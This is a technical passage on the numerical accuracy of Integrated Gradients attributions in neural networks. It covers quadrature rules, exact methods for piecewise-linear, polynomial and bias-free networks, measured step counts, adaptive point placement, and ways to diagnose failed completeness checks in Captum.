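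The same effect explains two residuals from Captum's tutorial. The function with a residual of 0.000012 has its kink exactly halfway along the path. With 51 Gauss-Legendre points, its residual would be about −0.03. The other function has its kink a third of the way along, so it doesn't benefit from that symmetry, and its residual was 0.0057 even with 100 points.

A jump in s limits every rule to an error of order 1/m. The jump affects the sum only through which points lie on each side of it, so moving it slightly between two neighbouring points changes the integral but not the sum. The possible error is roughly the size of the jump times the weight of one point. In a deep network, s has many jumps along a path, most of them small, and their errors partly cancel in a way that is hard to predict. The residual of a real network can therefore fluctuate as m grows, even when the overall trend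 is downwards.

Activation functions with milder corners lead to smaller errors. ELU, for example, is linear for positive arguments and exponential for negative ones, so its slope is continuous but has a corner at zero. *Asymptotic Error Analysis of Gauss Quadrature for Nonsmooth Functions* (Liu, 2025) shows that for integrands of this kind, the error of Gauss-Legendre quadrature shrinks like 1/m². The leading term contains cos((2m + 1)φ), where cos φ is the position of the corner on the interval from −1 to 1, so here too the error oscillates as m increases. If the corner's position is known, one can choose m to make the leading term small, or subtract the predicted error. The theorem does not cover the jumps in a ReLU network's slope, which are one degree rougher.

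Fully smooth activation functions remove the kinks but don't guarantee fast convergence. For example, the sigmoid σ(y), with the logit y going from −c to c, is analytic on the real line but has singularities in the complex plane at a distance of π from it. When c = 1, these are far away compared with the length of the path, and each additional Gauss-Legendre point eventually divides the error by about 41. When c = 10, each point divides it by 1.9. When c = 100, the sigmoid is nearly a step relative to the length of the path, and quadrature is almost as inaccurate as it would be for a real step. Each point then divides the error by only 1.06, so one more correct digit takes about 37 more points.

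One non-smooth component is also enough to prevent exponential convergence. *Residual Minimisation for Transport-Based Optimal Control* (2026) explains, for a different use of quadrature, that smooth activation functions alone are insufficient because convergence depends on the whole integrand. For IG, the integrand depends on every operation between the input and the chosen output, so a network with smooth activations still has kinks if it contains a max-pooling layer.

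If a network is piecewise linear, its gradient is constant between kinks, so anyone who knows where the kinks are can compute IG exactly, with one gradient per piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, find the kinks layer by layer. They split the path wherever the input of a ReLU changes sign, then repeat this within each piece for the next layer.

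Their toy example scores loan applicants by age x₁ (in years) and income x₂ (in thousands of dollars):

ReLU(−1.7x₁ + x₂ + 3)

Suppose an applicant goes from age 20 and an income of 30 to age 30 and an income of 50. The argument of the ReLU rises from −1 to 2, so it crosses zero a third of the way along the path. The gradient is zero before the crossing and (−1.7, 1) after it. The exact attributions are therefore −1.7 × 10 × 2/3 ≈ −11.3 for age and 1 × 20 × 2/3 ≈ 13.3 for income, which add up to the output difference of 2. With ten steps, the right-endpoint rule puts seven of its ten points after the crossing, so it uses a factor of 0.7 instead of 2/3 and gives −11.9 and 14, a total of 2.1.

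This approach takes a lot of compute for large models because of the number of pieces. Swain and Singhi estimate that it needs about 14,000 gradients per image. They also point out that it doesn't apply to networks with attention or layer normalisation, which are not piecewise linear.

### Polynomial networks

Another option is to design the model so that a small, fixed number of gradients gives an exact result. Feng and colleagues do this for graph neural networks, which take a graph such as a molecule as input. Each node, such as an atom, has a list of numbers, and each layer adds up the lists of neighbouring nodes and transforms the result. Their framework, APEX, uses an architecture called PolyGIN, whose output is a polynomial in the input features. PolyGIN is a variant of a standard model, the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN).

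PolyGIN replaces the ReLU with

z + θz²

where θ is a number learned in training. It also replaces the usual normalisation, which divides by statistics of the data, with multiplication by learned constants. Everything else in a block is linear, so only the square raises the degree of the polynomial, and it can at most double it. After L blocks, the logit has degree at most 2ᴸ, and its derivative with respect to any feature has degree at most 2ᴸ − 1. On the straight path every feature is a linear function of α, so the derivative is a polynomial in α of at most the same degree. An m-point Gauss-Legendre rule is exact up to degree 2m − 1. It follows that

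m = 2ᴸ⁻¹

points are enough, for any baseline. The product x₁x₂ has degree 2, like the output of a single block, and it needed one point.

Feng and colleagues test networks with four blocks, for which the derivative has degree at most 15 and eight points are enough. With eight, the residual falls to the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, while the other rules tested, including the trapezoid rule, still show a visible error with few points. The result holds for each feature's integral separately, so it guarantees the accuracy of the individual attributions as well as the total.

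The guarantee comes from the architecture. Captum's default of 50 Gauss-Legendre points is exact for polynomials up to degree 99, so it would also integrate a PolyGIN of up to six blocks without error. The advantage of APEX is that the user knows in advance how many points are enough. But that number doubles with every block, and a ten-block network would need 512. Repeated squaring can also make the numbers inside the network very large, so the paper uses networks of moderate depth.

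The restriction lowers accuracy slightly. The paper trains both architectures ten times on each of five datasets: BA-Shapes (a synthetic graph), Graph-SST2 (sentences classified by sentiment) and three molecule datasets.

| Dataset | GIN accuracy (%) | PolyGIN accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Training epochs, GIN / PolyGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 97.29 | 96.43 | −0.86 | 4,000 / 9,000 |
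| BBBP | 89.90 | 89.85 | −0.05 | 500 / 1,000 |
| BACE | 83.62 | 84.34 | +0.72 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Graph-SST2 | 90.95 | 90.23 | −0.72 | 20 / 20 |
| Mutagenicity | 81.78 | 80.98 | −0.80 | 100 / 800 |

The gain on BACE and the loss on BBBP are within the variation between runs. The other three losses are too large to be explained by that variation, especially the one on Graph-SST2, where accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points from run to run. PolyGIN also trained for longer on three of the datasets, up to eight times as long on Mutagenicity, a drawback that the accuracy figures don't measure.

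Exact integration made little difference to how well the attributions identified important nodes. On the same PolyGIN models, ordinary IG with 50 points did almost as well as APEX when Feng and colleagues removed the top-ranked nodes or kept only those. The practical benefit is mainly speed, since APEX needs eight gradients instead of 50. The guarantee covers only polynomial outputs such as logits, so it doesn't cover probabilities from a final softmax, which is not polynomial.

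### Networks without biases

For some networks, a single gradient is enough. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, consider networks that satisfy

F(αx) = αF(x) for every α ≥ 0

Removing the biases from a network made up only of linear, ReLU and max-pooling layers makes it nonnegatively homogeneous, so doubling every input doubles the output.

Differentiating both sides of the equation with respect to xᵢ shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x, for every positive α. The gradient is therefore constant along the straight path from the zero input to x, and IG with a zero baseline reduces to

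IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

Differentiating with respect to α instead and setting α = 1 gives Σᵢ xᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ = F(x). The output at the zero baseline is 0, so F(x) is also the output difference, and completeness holds.

Bias-free ReLU networks still have kinks, but a path that starts at zero doesn't cross them. Scaling the input by a positive number scales the input of every unit by the same number, so no unit changes sign along the path. Biases shift the kinks away from the origin, so the path can cross them. This is why the formula fails for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which has two biases.

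The result extends to functions of a higher degree k, for which F(αx) = αᵏF(x), if the formula is multiplied by 1/k. For x₁x₂, which has degree 2, the gradient at (1, 1) is 1 for each feature, and halving it gives the correct attributions.

To measure how removing the biases affects accuracy, Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct category is among the model's five highest-scoring categories, fell from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16, and from 92.56% to 91.12% for a variant of ResNet-50. The last drop is an increase of about a fifth in the number of errors.

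Hesse and colleagues also compared the one-gradient formula with a numerical approximation of IG. The attributions differed by 79% to 98% on average on the ordinary networks, but by at most 1.2% on the bias-free networks. They put the smaller difference down to the numerical approximation.

The saving matters most when developers use attributions during training, for example to discourage a model from relying on certain features, because every training step then needs new attributions. In a timing test on ResNet-50, one training step took 1.12 seconds with expected gradients and 32 baseline samples, about 130 times as long as the 0.0086 seconds it took with the single gradient.

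The one-gradient formula depends on the zero baseline, because a path from any other starting point doesn't run straight out from the origin and can cross kinks. The baseline must be zero in the units that the network receives. Image classifiers usually subtract the average colour of the training data first, so a zero input is a uniform patch of that colour, not a black image. A user who wants a black baseline for such a network has to integrate numerically and choose a step count.

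## How many steps real networks need, and where to put them

Developers can stop adding steps when the residual is small or when the individual attributions stop changing. The residual can become small well before the attributions stop changing, because their errors can cancel in the sum. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which splits an output among paths through a network, reports a residual below 1% of the output difference at 8 steps, so it separately checks the individual contributions against a run with 512 steps.

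### Measured step counts

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps of the right-endpoint rule were enough to keep the error within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for an English-to-German translation system because the network was "highly nonlinear". The output in that case was the probability of each word piece in the translation.

Hesse and colleagues tested whether the scores stop changing as steps are added. They computed IG for AlexNet on ImageNet photographs with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 steps, and measured the mean absolute difference from a 300-step run. They found about 128 steps sufficient. But the 300-step run also has an error. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of steps, the difference between 128 and 300 steps is only 57% of the true error at 128 steps, and the difference between 256 and 300 is only 15% of the true error at 256. A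 reference run should therefore have many times more steps than the runs compared with it.

Swain and Singhi measured the residual for another image classifier, InceptionV3, on about 40,000 photographs that the network classified correctly. With evenly spaced points, the average relative residual was 71% at 16 steps, 37% at 32, 17% at 64 and 6.6% at 128. Each doubling cut the residual roughly in half, so 256 steps would probably bring it below the 5% mark.

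Language models seem to need more steps. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use IG to find important words that a model's explanation of its own answer has left out. To choose m, they tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps on 100 examples from each of three datasets and recorded the convergence delta. For Falcon3-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the delta hardly changed beyond about 500 steps. For Qwen2.5-7B, it varied more and fell more slowly, so they used 1,000. They suggest that the architecture may explain the difference but don't test this. A delta that has stopped falling can still be large, so using 500 steps doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. The method computes a separate attribution for every token of the answer, so a four-token answer at 500 steps takes 2,000 gradients.

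*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) attributes a language model's uncertainty about a medical question to the question's words. It uses expected gradients with other questions as baselines, drawing 512 random samples per question for SmolLM3-3B and three sets of 1,024 for Llama-2-7B. Its controlled examples show that the ranking of tokens can be stable while the attribution values are still inaccurate. A test of whether the attributions have converged should therefore compare their values as well as their ranking.

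Much smaller step counts occur in work on the internal parts of language models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses seven steps, and tests how its main result, a difference in similarity between attributions, depends on that choice:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The result is stable from four steps on, but it is also the same at two and three steps. A researcher who added one step at a time and stopped as soon as two results in a row agreed would have reported 0.10, well under half the final value. Doubling from one step to two and then four would have avoided this. The test also covers only one summary number, which can stay the same even when the scores behind it change.

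The next table collects the measurements for input attributions on a fixed path.

| Source | Network and output | Rule | Criterion | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundararajan and colleagues | Several networks, mostly class probabilities | Right | Sum within 5% | 20–300 |
| Sundararajan and colleagues | Translation, token probability | Right | Approximate sum | 100–1,000 |
| Hesse and colleagues | AlexNet, logit | Not stated | Agreement with 300 steps | About 128 |
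| Swain and Singhi | InceptionV3, class score | Evenly spaced | Relative residual | 6.6% at 128 |
| Wang and Atanasova | Falcon, Llama and Mistral, answer tokens | Not stated | Delta levels off | About 500 |
| Wang and Atanasova | Qwen, answer tokens | Not stated | Delta levels off | 1,000 used |

The rows show that a default of 50 steps can be far too low. They differ in network, output and criterion all at once, so we can't tell from them how much each one matters.

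### A ramp that falls between the steps

A function of one feature shows how evenly spaced steps can fail. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The output is 0 up to x = 0.503, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.513, and stays at 1 from there on. Two ReLUs are enough to build it:

F(x) = 100 ReLU(x − 0.503) − 100 ReLU(x − 0.513)

The slope is 100 on the ramp and 0 everywhere else, so the exact attribution is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which equals the output difference.

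With 50 steps, the right-endpoint rule evaluates the gradient at 0.50 and 0.52 but nowhere in between. Every gradient it samples is 0, so its total is 0. The midpoint rule has a point at 0.51, which is on the ramp. It multiplies the slope of 100 by the weight 1/50 and gets a total of 2. The two middle points of 50-point Gauss-Legendre quadrature are at about 0.484 and 0.516, so it also misses the ramp and returns 0.

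If k of m evenly spaced points land on a ramp of width w, the total is k/(mw). With 50 steps, the ramp is half a step wide, so k is 0 or 1 and the total is 0 or 2. With 100 steps, the ramp is exactly one step wide, so one point lands on it and the total is 1. That total is correct only by luck, since the right rule gives 0.67 with 150 steps. The number of points on the ramp is within 1 of mw, so an error below 5% is guaranteed only once mw reaches 20, which takes 2,000 steps.

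The failure at 50 steps shows up in the residual, which is −1 or +1 when the output difference is 1. Checking only whether the attribution has stopped changing would miss it, because the right rule gives 0 with both 25 and 50 steps.

### Saturation

An output is saturated where it no longer changes much with further movement along the path. In image classifiers, much of the path can be saturated, because the network recognises the object while the photograph is still faint and making the photograph brighter adds little to the score.

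Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured this for three networks on 2,500 ImageNet photographs in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020). They explained the logit of the correct class using a zero baseline and the right-endpoint rule with 200 steps. For each photograph, they found the first point on the path where the logit had covered 90% of its total change, and split IG there. Left IG integrates up to that point and Right IG integrates over the rest, so the two add up to ordinary IG.

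| Network | Average point where 90% is reached | Size of Right IG relative to Left IG | Similarity of Left IG to full IG | Similarity of Right IG to full IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.280 | 2.54 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.382 | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.489 | 1.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The size is the sum of the attributions' magnitudes, and the similarity is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for proportional attributions. By completeness, Left IG sums to 90% of the output difference and Right IG to 10%, yet Right IG is about twice as large. The gradients in the saturated part are smaller than at the steep rise but far from zero, and the saturated part covers more of the path. Its attributions add little to the total because the positive and negative ones nearly cancel.

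The residual depends only on s(α), the rate at which the output changes along the path. In the saturated part of the path, s is close to zero, so poor sampling there may have little effect on the residual. But much of the magnitude of the individual attributions comes from that part, so poor sampling can still distort them. Moving all the steps to where the output rises could therefore shrink the residual while making the attributions less accurate.

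Miglani and colleagues propose using Left IG on its own. They tested it by removing 10% of the pixels at a time and plotting the output in two curves, one starting with the pixels with the highest attributions and the other with the lowest. A larger gap between the curves indicates a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the gap was 0.284 for Left IG, 0.249 for full IG and 0.157 for Right IG, and the order was the same for the other networks. Left IG's attributions also changed less when they added a little noise to the image.

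But Left IG explains a different input. Stopping the path a fraction α* of the way along gives exactly the IG attributions for the point reached, x' + α*(x − x'). For Inception-v3, that point is on average a version of the photograph with 28% of its contrast. The scores add up to the change in output for this faded image but fall 10% short of the change for the original.

The choice of output also changes where the steep part of the path lies. The gradient of a class probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Explaining the probability instead of the logit can therefore shrink the gradients in the saturated part, as Miglani and colleagues note. It can also concentrate the change in the output in a shorter stretch of the path, so a step count that works for the logit may be too low for the probability.

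*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that in language models, gradients are large near an all-zero baseline and dominate the integral, which would suggest putting extra steps at the start of the path. But the paper objects that these nearly empty inputs are unlike anything the model normally receives, and concludes that IG performs poorly for large language models. Placing the steps better doesn't answer this objection, because it only brings the computed scores closer to the same integral.

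### RiemannOpt

Swain and Singhi choose the points in advance with an algorithm called RiemannOpt. It estimates where on the path the gradients change fastest and puts more points there:

1. Take a small sample of images, and compute each feature's contribution to the integral at evenly spaced points on the path.
2. For each feature, subtract the values at neighbouring points and divide by the spacing, which estimates how fast the contribution is changing.
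3. Average the absolute values over all features and images. Interpolating between the points gives a curve A(α).
4. Choose the points that minimise the error bound ½ Σ A(αₖ)(αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)².
5. Use these points for every image.

Taking absolute values before averaging is important because changes that would cancel across features in s(α) still raise the curve A. The saturated part of the path therefore still gets points if the individual gradients vary there.

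When there are many points, the bound is roughly half the integral of A(α)h(α), where h(α) is the spacing near α. For a fixed number of points, it is smallest when h is proportional to 1/√A, so a stretch where the gradients change four times as fast should have points twice as close together. If A is 100 on the first tenth of the path and 1 on the rest, the best schedule puts 53% of the points in that first tenth and cuts the bound to a third of its value for even spacing. The bound still shrinks only like 1/m, so better placement improves only the constant.

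Swain and Singhi computed gradients at 128 points for each of 200 images, 25,600 in total, and then searched for the minimum with Powell's method, an optimisation procedure that needs no derivatives. Each model needs this computation only once. Averaged over the 40,000 images in the evaluation, it adds less than one gradient per image.

For IG, the curve peaked about a tenth of the way from the black image to the photograph, where the objects become visible to the network. The plots for individual images looked similar, which supports using one set of points for all of them. The paper also tested BlurIG, whose path goes from a blurred image to a sharp one. There the gradients changed fastest about 80% of the way along, when most of the sharpening happens. The average relative residuals were:

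| Points | IG, even | IG, RiemannOpt | BlurIG, even | BlurIG, RiemannOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 0.886 | 0.269 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 | 0.554 | 0.123 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 | 0.268 | 0.058 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.114 | 0.041 |

For BlurIG, 16 chosen points do as well as 64 evenly spaced ones. For ordinary IG, 16 chosen points do almost as well as 32, but a residual of 40% is still too large for most purposes. At 128 points, where IG begins to be accurate, choosing the points gives almost no gain, possibly because the curve A itself came from 128 points and contains no finer detail. Swain and Singhi compare their schedule only with even spacing, so the experiment doesn't show whether it beats switching to the midpoint rule, which takes no preparation.

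RiemannOpt helped least with Guided IG, whose path adapts to avoid large gradients. With 128 points, the relative residual was 0.612 for even spacing and 0.610 for RiemannOpt. Swain and Singhi suggest that this is because the points affect the path in Guided IG's implementation, while the error bound assumes a fixed path.

They also report improvements of up to 20% in the insertion score, which measures how quickly a class score recovers as pixels are restored in order of attribution. They assume that a more accurate integral generally gives a better insertion score. The Left IG experiments cast some doubt on this assumption, because the network's output responded more strongly to a ranking that left out part of the integral. The residuals are better evidence of numerical accuracy than the insertion score is.

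### Integrated Decision Gradients

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, place the points separately for each image, according to where its output rises. Their method, IDG, combines this adaptive sampling with a new definition of the attributions. The sampling works as follows:

1. Run the model at N evenly spaced points on the path and record the output.
2. Calculate what share of the total output change occurs in each interval.
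3. Give each interval that share of the M gradient evaluations, rounded to a whole number.
4. Space the evaluations evenly within each interval, and weight each gradient by the interval's length divided by the number of evaluations in it.

On the ramp with N = M = 50, the whole change occurs between 0.50 and 0.52, so all 50 gradients are taken there. The points are 0.0004 apart, and 25 of them are on the ramp. Ordinary IG at these points gives 25 × 100 × 0.0004 = 1, the exact answer. In one of the paper's photographs, 31 of 50 points fell in the first fifth of the path, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2.

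The extra computation is N runs of the model without gradients. A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so setting N = M adds about a third to the total computation. Walker and colleagues varied each number on ten images and recommend N = M.

For ordinary IG, this sampling can miss contributions that cancel, a weakness that doesn't appear with the ramp. Suppose that, over one interval, one feature raises the output by 1 and another lowers it by 1. The output doesn't change, so the algorithm places no points in the interval and misses both contributions. The residual is unaffected because the two errors cancel. Miglani and colleagues found that such cancellation is common in the saturated part of the path. The algorithm also places no points in an interval where the output falls, so it is suited to outputs that only rise.

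IDG avoids much of this problem by changing what it integrates. It multiplies each gradient by s(α), which Walker and colleagues call the importance factor:

IDGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x')) × s(α) dα

Where the output is flat, s is zero and the gradients don't count, so leaving out those points does no harm. But IDG doesn't converge to IG as the number of points grows, because the weighting defines a different attribution. Its scores add up to

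Σᵢ IDGᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ s(α)² dα

and completeness requires the integral of s, not of s². On the ramp, the IDG score is 100² × 0.01 = 100, although the output rises by only 1.

IDG can violate completeness even when the output never decreases along the path, contrary to what Walker and colleagues claim. For example, let F(x) = x/2, with baseline 0 and input 1. The output rises steadily by 0.5, but the IDG score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Their proof treats the weighting as a change in the speed of travel along the path, but changing the speed doesn't affect a path integral and the weighting does. IDG users therefore can't use the completeness check, because running the model on the input and the baseline doesn't give the total that the scores should reach. The main test of convergence is instead whether the scores stop changing.

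The paper uses ResNet-101 to separate the effect of the sampling from that of the weighting. A good attribution should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score, which tracks the output as the top-ranked pixels are removed.

| Method | Sampling | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Even | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| IG | Adaptive | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| IDG | Even | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| IDG | Adaptive | 0.586 | 0.110 |

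Adaptive sampling improves IG only slightly, and part of that improvement may come from leaving out saturated gradients rather than from a more accurate integral. It helps IDG more, because the importance factor concentrates the integrand on a short part of the path. On one example image, IDG with 50 adaptive steps produced a heatmap as good as the one from 600 even steps. On 5,000 images and three networks, IDG had the best score in all twelve tests against IG and three IG variants. These tests support IDG as a method for ranking pixels, but they don't measure how the output difference divides among the pixels.

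### When to stop adding steps

A practical rule for ordinary IG is to double m until both the residual and the individual attributions are stable. One way to compare the attributions at m and 2m steps is to calculate their correlation. Correlation alone would miss an error that makes every attribution 10% too large, but the residual would catch it unless the output difference is near zero. It is safer to compare the values directly:

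change = Σ |aᵢ(2m) − aᵢ(m)| / Σ |aᵢ(2m)|

The rule then has four steps:

1. Start with a moderate number, such as 50, and compute the attributions and the residual.
2. Double m and compute both again, along with the change.
3. Stop when the residual and the changes in the individual attributions are well below the smallest attribution that anyone will interpret.
4. Double once more to confirm.

The size of the last change also indicates how much error remains. The error left at 2m steps is about as large as the change from m to 2m if the error shrinks like 1/m, and about a third of that change if it shrinks like 1/m². In a network with many kinks the error fluctuates, so these are only rough guides.

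With the right-endpoint rule, doubling the number of steps reuses every gradient already computed. The 2m points consist of the m points already used and the m points of the midpoint rule, so the new attributions are the average of the two rules' results. On the ramp, 50 steps gave 0 with the right-endpoint rule and 2 with the midpoint rule, so 100 right-endpoint steps give 1. Gauss-Legendre quadrature uses new points each time, so going from 50 to 100 to 200 steps takes 350 gradients instead of 200. It may still need fewer gradients overall if the model is smooth enough for it to converge early.

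The confirming run guards against cases where both tests pass by accident. Suppose two features go from 0 to 1 together, and the output is the ramp function of the first minus the ramp function of the second. The correct attributions are 1 and −1, and the output difference is 0. With 25 steps, the right rule gives attributions of 0 and 0, with a residual of 0, and 50 steps give the same result. The rule gives 1 and −1 only after the next doubling, to 100 steps.

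## Finding the cause of a failed check

When the residual is too large, repeating the calculation with the same settings and doubling the step count m are two quick ways to narrow down the cause. If the residual changes between identical runs, part of the calculation is random. If it shrinks towards zero as m grows, there were too few steps. If it levels off at a nonzero value, extra steps won't help, and the fault is in the sum, the output difference, the gradients or the function itself.

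A shrinking residual can still be heading for a value other than zero. Suppose it is 0.30 with 50 steps, 0.20 with 100 and 0.15 with 200. Each doubling halves its distance from 0.10, so it will never get below 0.10. If the integration error is proportional to 1/m, the limit is

2 × residual(2m) − residual(m)

which here is 2 × 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.10. This calculation has too few steps and another fault as well. The estimate is trustworthy only if several doublings give about the same limit.

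### Residuals that vary between runs

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, causes large residuals if the model is still in training mode when someone computes attributions. For example, if F(x) = x and dropout applies to x at a rate of one half, the model returns 0 half the time and 2x otherwise. With baseline 0 and input 1, each gradient on the path is 0 or 2, and the average over many steps is close to 1, which is the correct attribution. But the check runs the model only once on the input, which returns 0 or 2. The residual is therefore close to +1 or −1, and adding more steps does not remove it.

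Switching the model to evaluation mode turns dropout off. Captum's introductory example does this and also fixes the random seeds. With dropout on, fixed seeds would give the same wrong residual on every run, so a test for randomness has to use different seeds.

Evaluation mode also prevents an error that doesn't show up in repeated runs. In training mode, batch normalisation rescales each unit by the mean and variance of the current batch. Captum puts all the path points into one batch by default, so the output at each point depends on the others. The output difference comes from separate runs on the input and the baseline, which have different batch statistics. The attributions and the output difference are therefore computed from different functions, and the residual levels off as path points are added but stays the same from run to run. Changing `internal_batch_size`, which limits how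 many path points Captum processes together, tests for this error. The attributions should stay the same apart from rounding.

Some methods are random by design. According to Captum's *attribution algorithms*, Gradient SHAP adds Gaussian noise to the input several times and picks a random point on the path each time. Its residual should shrink as the number of samples grows. Repeating the calculation with different seeds and averaging the signed residuals can show whether sampling noise is the only problem. If ten runs have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error of the mean is about 0.01. Sampling noise alone would hardly ever produce a mean that far from zero, so the calculation also has a systematic error.

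The hardware can also matter. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, found that Guided IG's heatmaps looked starkly different on a GPU and on a CPU. This is probably because Guided IG chooses its path from the gradients as it goes, so a tiny rounding difference can change the path. To investigate, they compared each method's heatmaps for a photograph and a JPEG-compressed copy, and Guided IG's changed the most of the six methods tested. But compression alters the input, so this experiment measures sensitivity to small changes in the image and doesn't isolate rounding. Running the same image on both devices in higher precision would test the effect of rounding more directly.

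### Residuals that level off

Different mistakes can leave the same residual. Let F = x₁x₂ − x₃, with baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (2, 3, 1). The output rises by 5, and the exact attributions are 3, 3 and −1. The midpoint rule has no integration error on this function, so none of the residuals in the table depend on the step count.

| Mistake | Sum of scores | Output difference used | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
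| None | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Output difference taken from the sigmoid of F | 5 | 0.493 | 4.507 |
| Output difference taken from baseline (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| x₃ missing from the sum | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| No gradient reaches x₃ | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Absolute values in the sum | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ switched off | 1.5 | 5 | −3.5 |

Three of the mistakes leave a residual of exactly 1. Comparing the gradients with ordinary runs of the model can separate them. The output along the path is g(α) = 6α² − α, and there are two ways to get its slope. One is to add up the gradients times the changes in the features, as IG does. The other uses only the model's outputs on either side of α, with a small h such as 0.01:

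(g(α + h) − g(α − h)) / (2h)

Both should give 12α − 1. If no gradient reaches x₃, the gradients give 12α, and the two slopes differ by 1 all along the path. If the slopes agree, the gradients are correct, and the next step is to compare g(1) − g(0) with the output difference used in the check. With the wrong baseline, these are 5 and 4. If they also agree, the error is in the sum, for example because x₃ was left out.

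It's best to compare slopes at a handful of random points, because a kink can spoil the comparison at any one of them. The outputs also need enough precision, since dividing by 2h magnifies rounding errors.

### Mistakes in the sum or the output difference

If the user requests the delta together with the attributions, Captum computes both with the same target, baseline and extra arguments. Mismatches are more likely if the user calls `compute_convergence_delta` separately. That function accepts scores from any method and sums them unchanged. If the user forgets to specify a class, it also sums the outputs over all classes. If those outputs are probabilities, they add up to 1 at both the input and the baseline, so the output difference is 0 and the residual equals the sum of the attributions. If the baseline is `None`, the function uses zeros, even if the attributions were computed with a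 different baseline.

Every feature that differs between the baseline and the actual input must have a score in the sum, and everything else must stay the same in both runs. For example, if a model diagnoses skin lesions from a photograph and the patient's age, the sum needs a score for age whenever the baseline age differs from the patient's. You can test whether a feature is missing from the sum by changing it from its baseline value to its actual value while holding the others fixed. In the table's example, changing x₃ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, which accounts for the residual. If the missing feature interacts with others, the change in the output matches the residual only approximately, but it still shows that the feature belongs in the sum.

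For text, one input that people overlook is the attention mask, which marks the positions that contain real words rather than padding. In XU-RS, the baseline questions can be longer or shorter than the question being explained. Achara and colleagues cut or pad them to the same length, and keep the original question's mask and token positions for both the gradients and the baseline output. If the baseline question ran with its own mask, the change of mask would also affect the output difference, and no token's score would include that effect.

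The attributions for the components of a token's embedding also have to be combined into one score per token. XU-RS ranks tokens by the Euclidean norm of their attributions, which discards the signs. If a token's two attributions are 0.3 and −0.4, their sum is −0.1 but their norm is 0.5. Norms are never negative, so they can't add up to a fall in the output. Achara and colleagues therefore use the norms only for ranking and check completeness with the signed values.

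Residuals from different baselines can also cancel out, so when Achara and colleagues compute complete integrals, they check each baseline's residual before averaging. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a guide for users of the genomics library tangermeme, also states that convergence deltas must be calculated before aggregation.

Setting Captum's `multiply_by_inputs` to `False` makes the scores average slopes, which are 1.5, 1 and −1 in the table's example. Multiplying each score by the change in its feature gives 3, 3 and −1. The residual disappears when these are added, which confirms that the setting caused the failure. The check can't detect this mistake on an input where every feature changes by exactly 1, because multiplying by 1 leaves the scores unchanged.

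### Gradients that don't match the function

PyTorch users can detach part of a calculation so that it still affects the output but passes no gradient back. They often do this deliberately in training, for example to keep one part of a network fixed. In the table's example, detaching x₃ sets its attribution to 0. PyTorch normally stops with an error if nothing connects the output to the inputs, but a model with only one detached branch runs without any warning.

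Custom gradients can make a residual positive or negative. For example, rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so developers who train networks with rounded values often replace that slope with 1. Suppose F rounds x to the nearest whole number, and x goes from 0 to 1.4. The output rises by 1, but the substitute gradient gives an attribution of 1.4, so the residual is 0.4 however many steps are used. An input of 1 would pass the check by accident, because the attribution and the change in output would both be 1.

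Some attribution methods replace the gradients of ReLUs with their own rules, and certain versions of layer-wise relevance propagation lose part of the total by design. If a developer adds such rules to a network and forgets to remove them, later IG calculations will also use them. A quick test is to recompute the attributions on a freshly loaded copy of the model.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Large models often run in 16-bit arithmetic, usually FP16 or BF16. Between 16 and 32, FP16 values are 1/64 apart and BF16 values are 1/8 apart. If a logit rises from 0 to 20 in BF16, rounding the output alone can change the residual by about 0.06. More integration steps can't remove that error, and they may not add new points to the path. BF16 has only 128 values from 0.5 up to 1, so a feature that goes from 0 to 1 in 1,000 steps repeats many values.

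FP16 also has a narrow range. Its largest number is 65,504, and it rounds gradients smaller in magnitude than about 0.00000003 to zero. One of Achara and colleagues' attributions for Llama-2-7B produced infinite or undefined values in FP16 but finite ones in BF16, which has about the same range as 32-bit arithmetic. BF16 prevents this kind of failure but rounds more coarsely.

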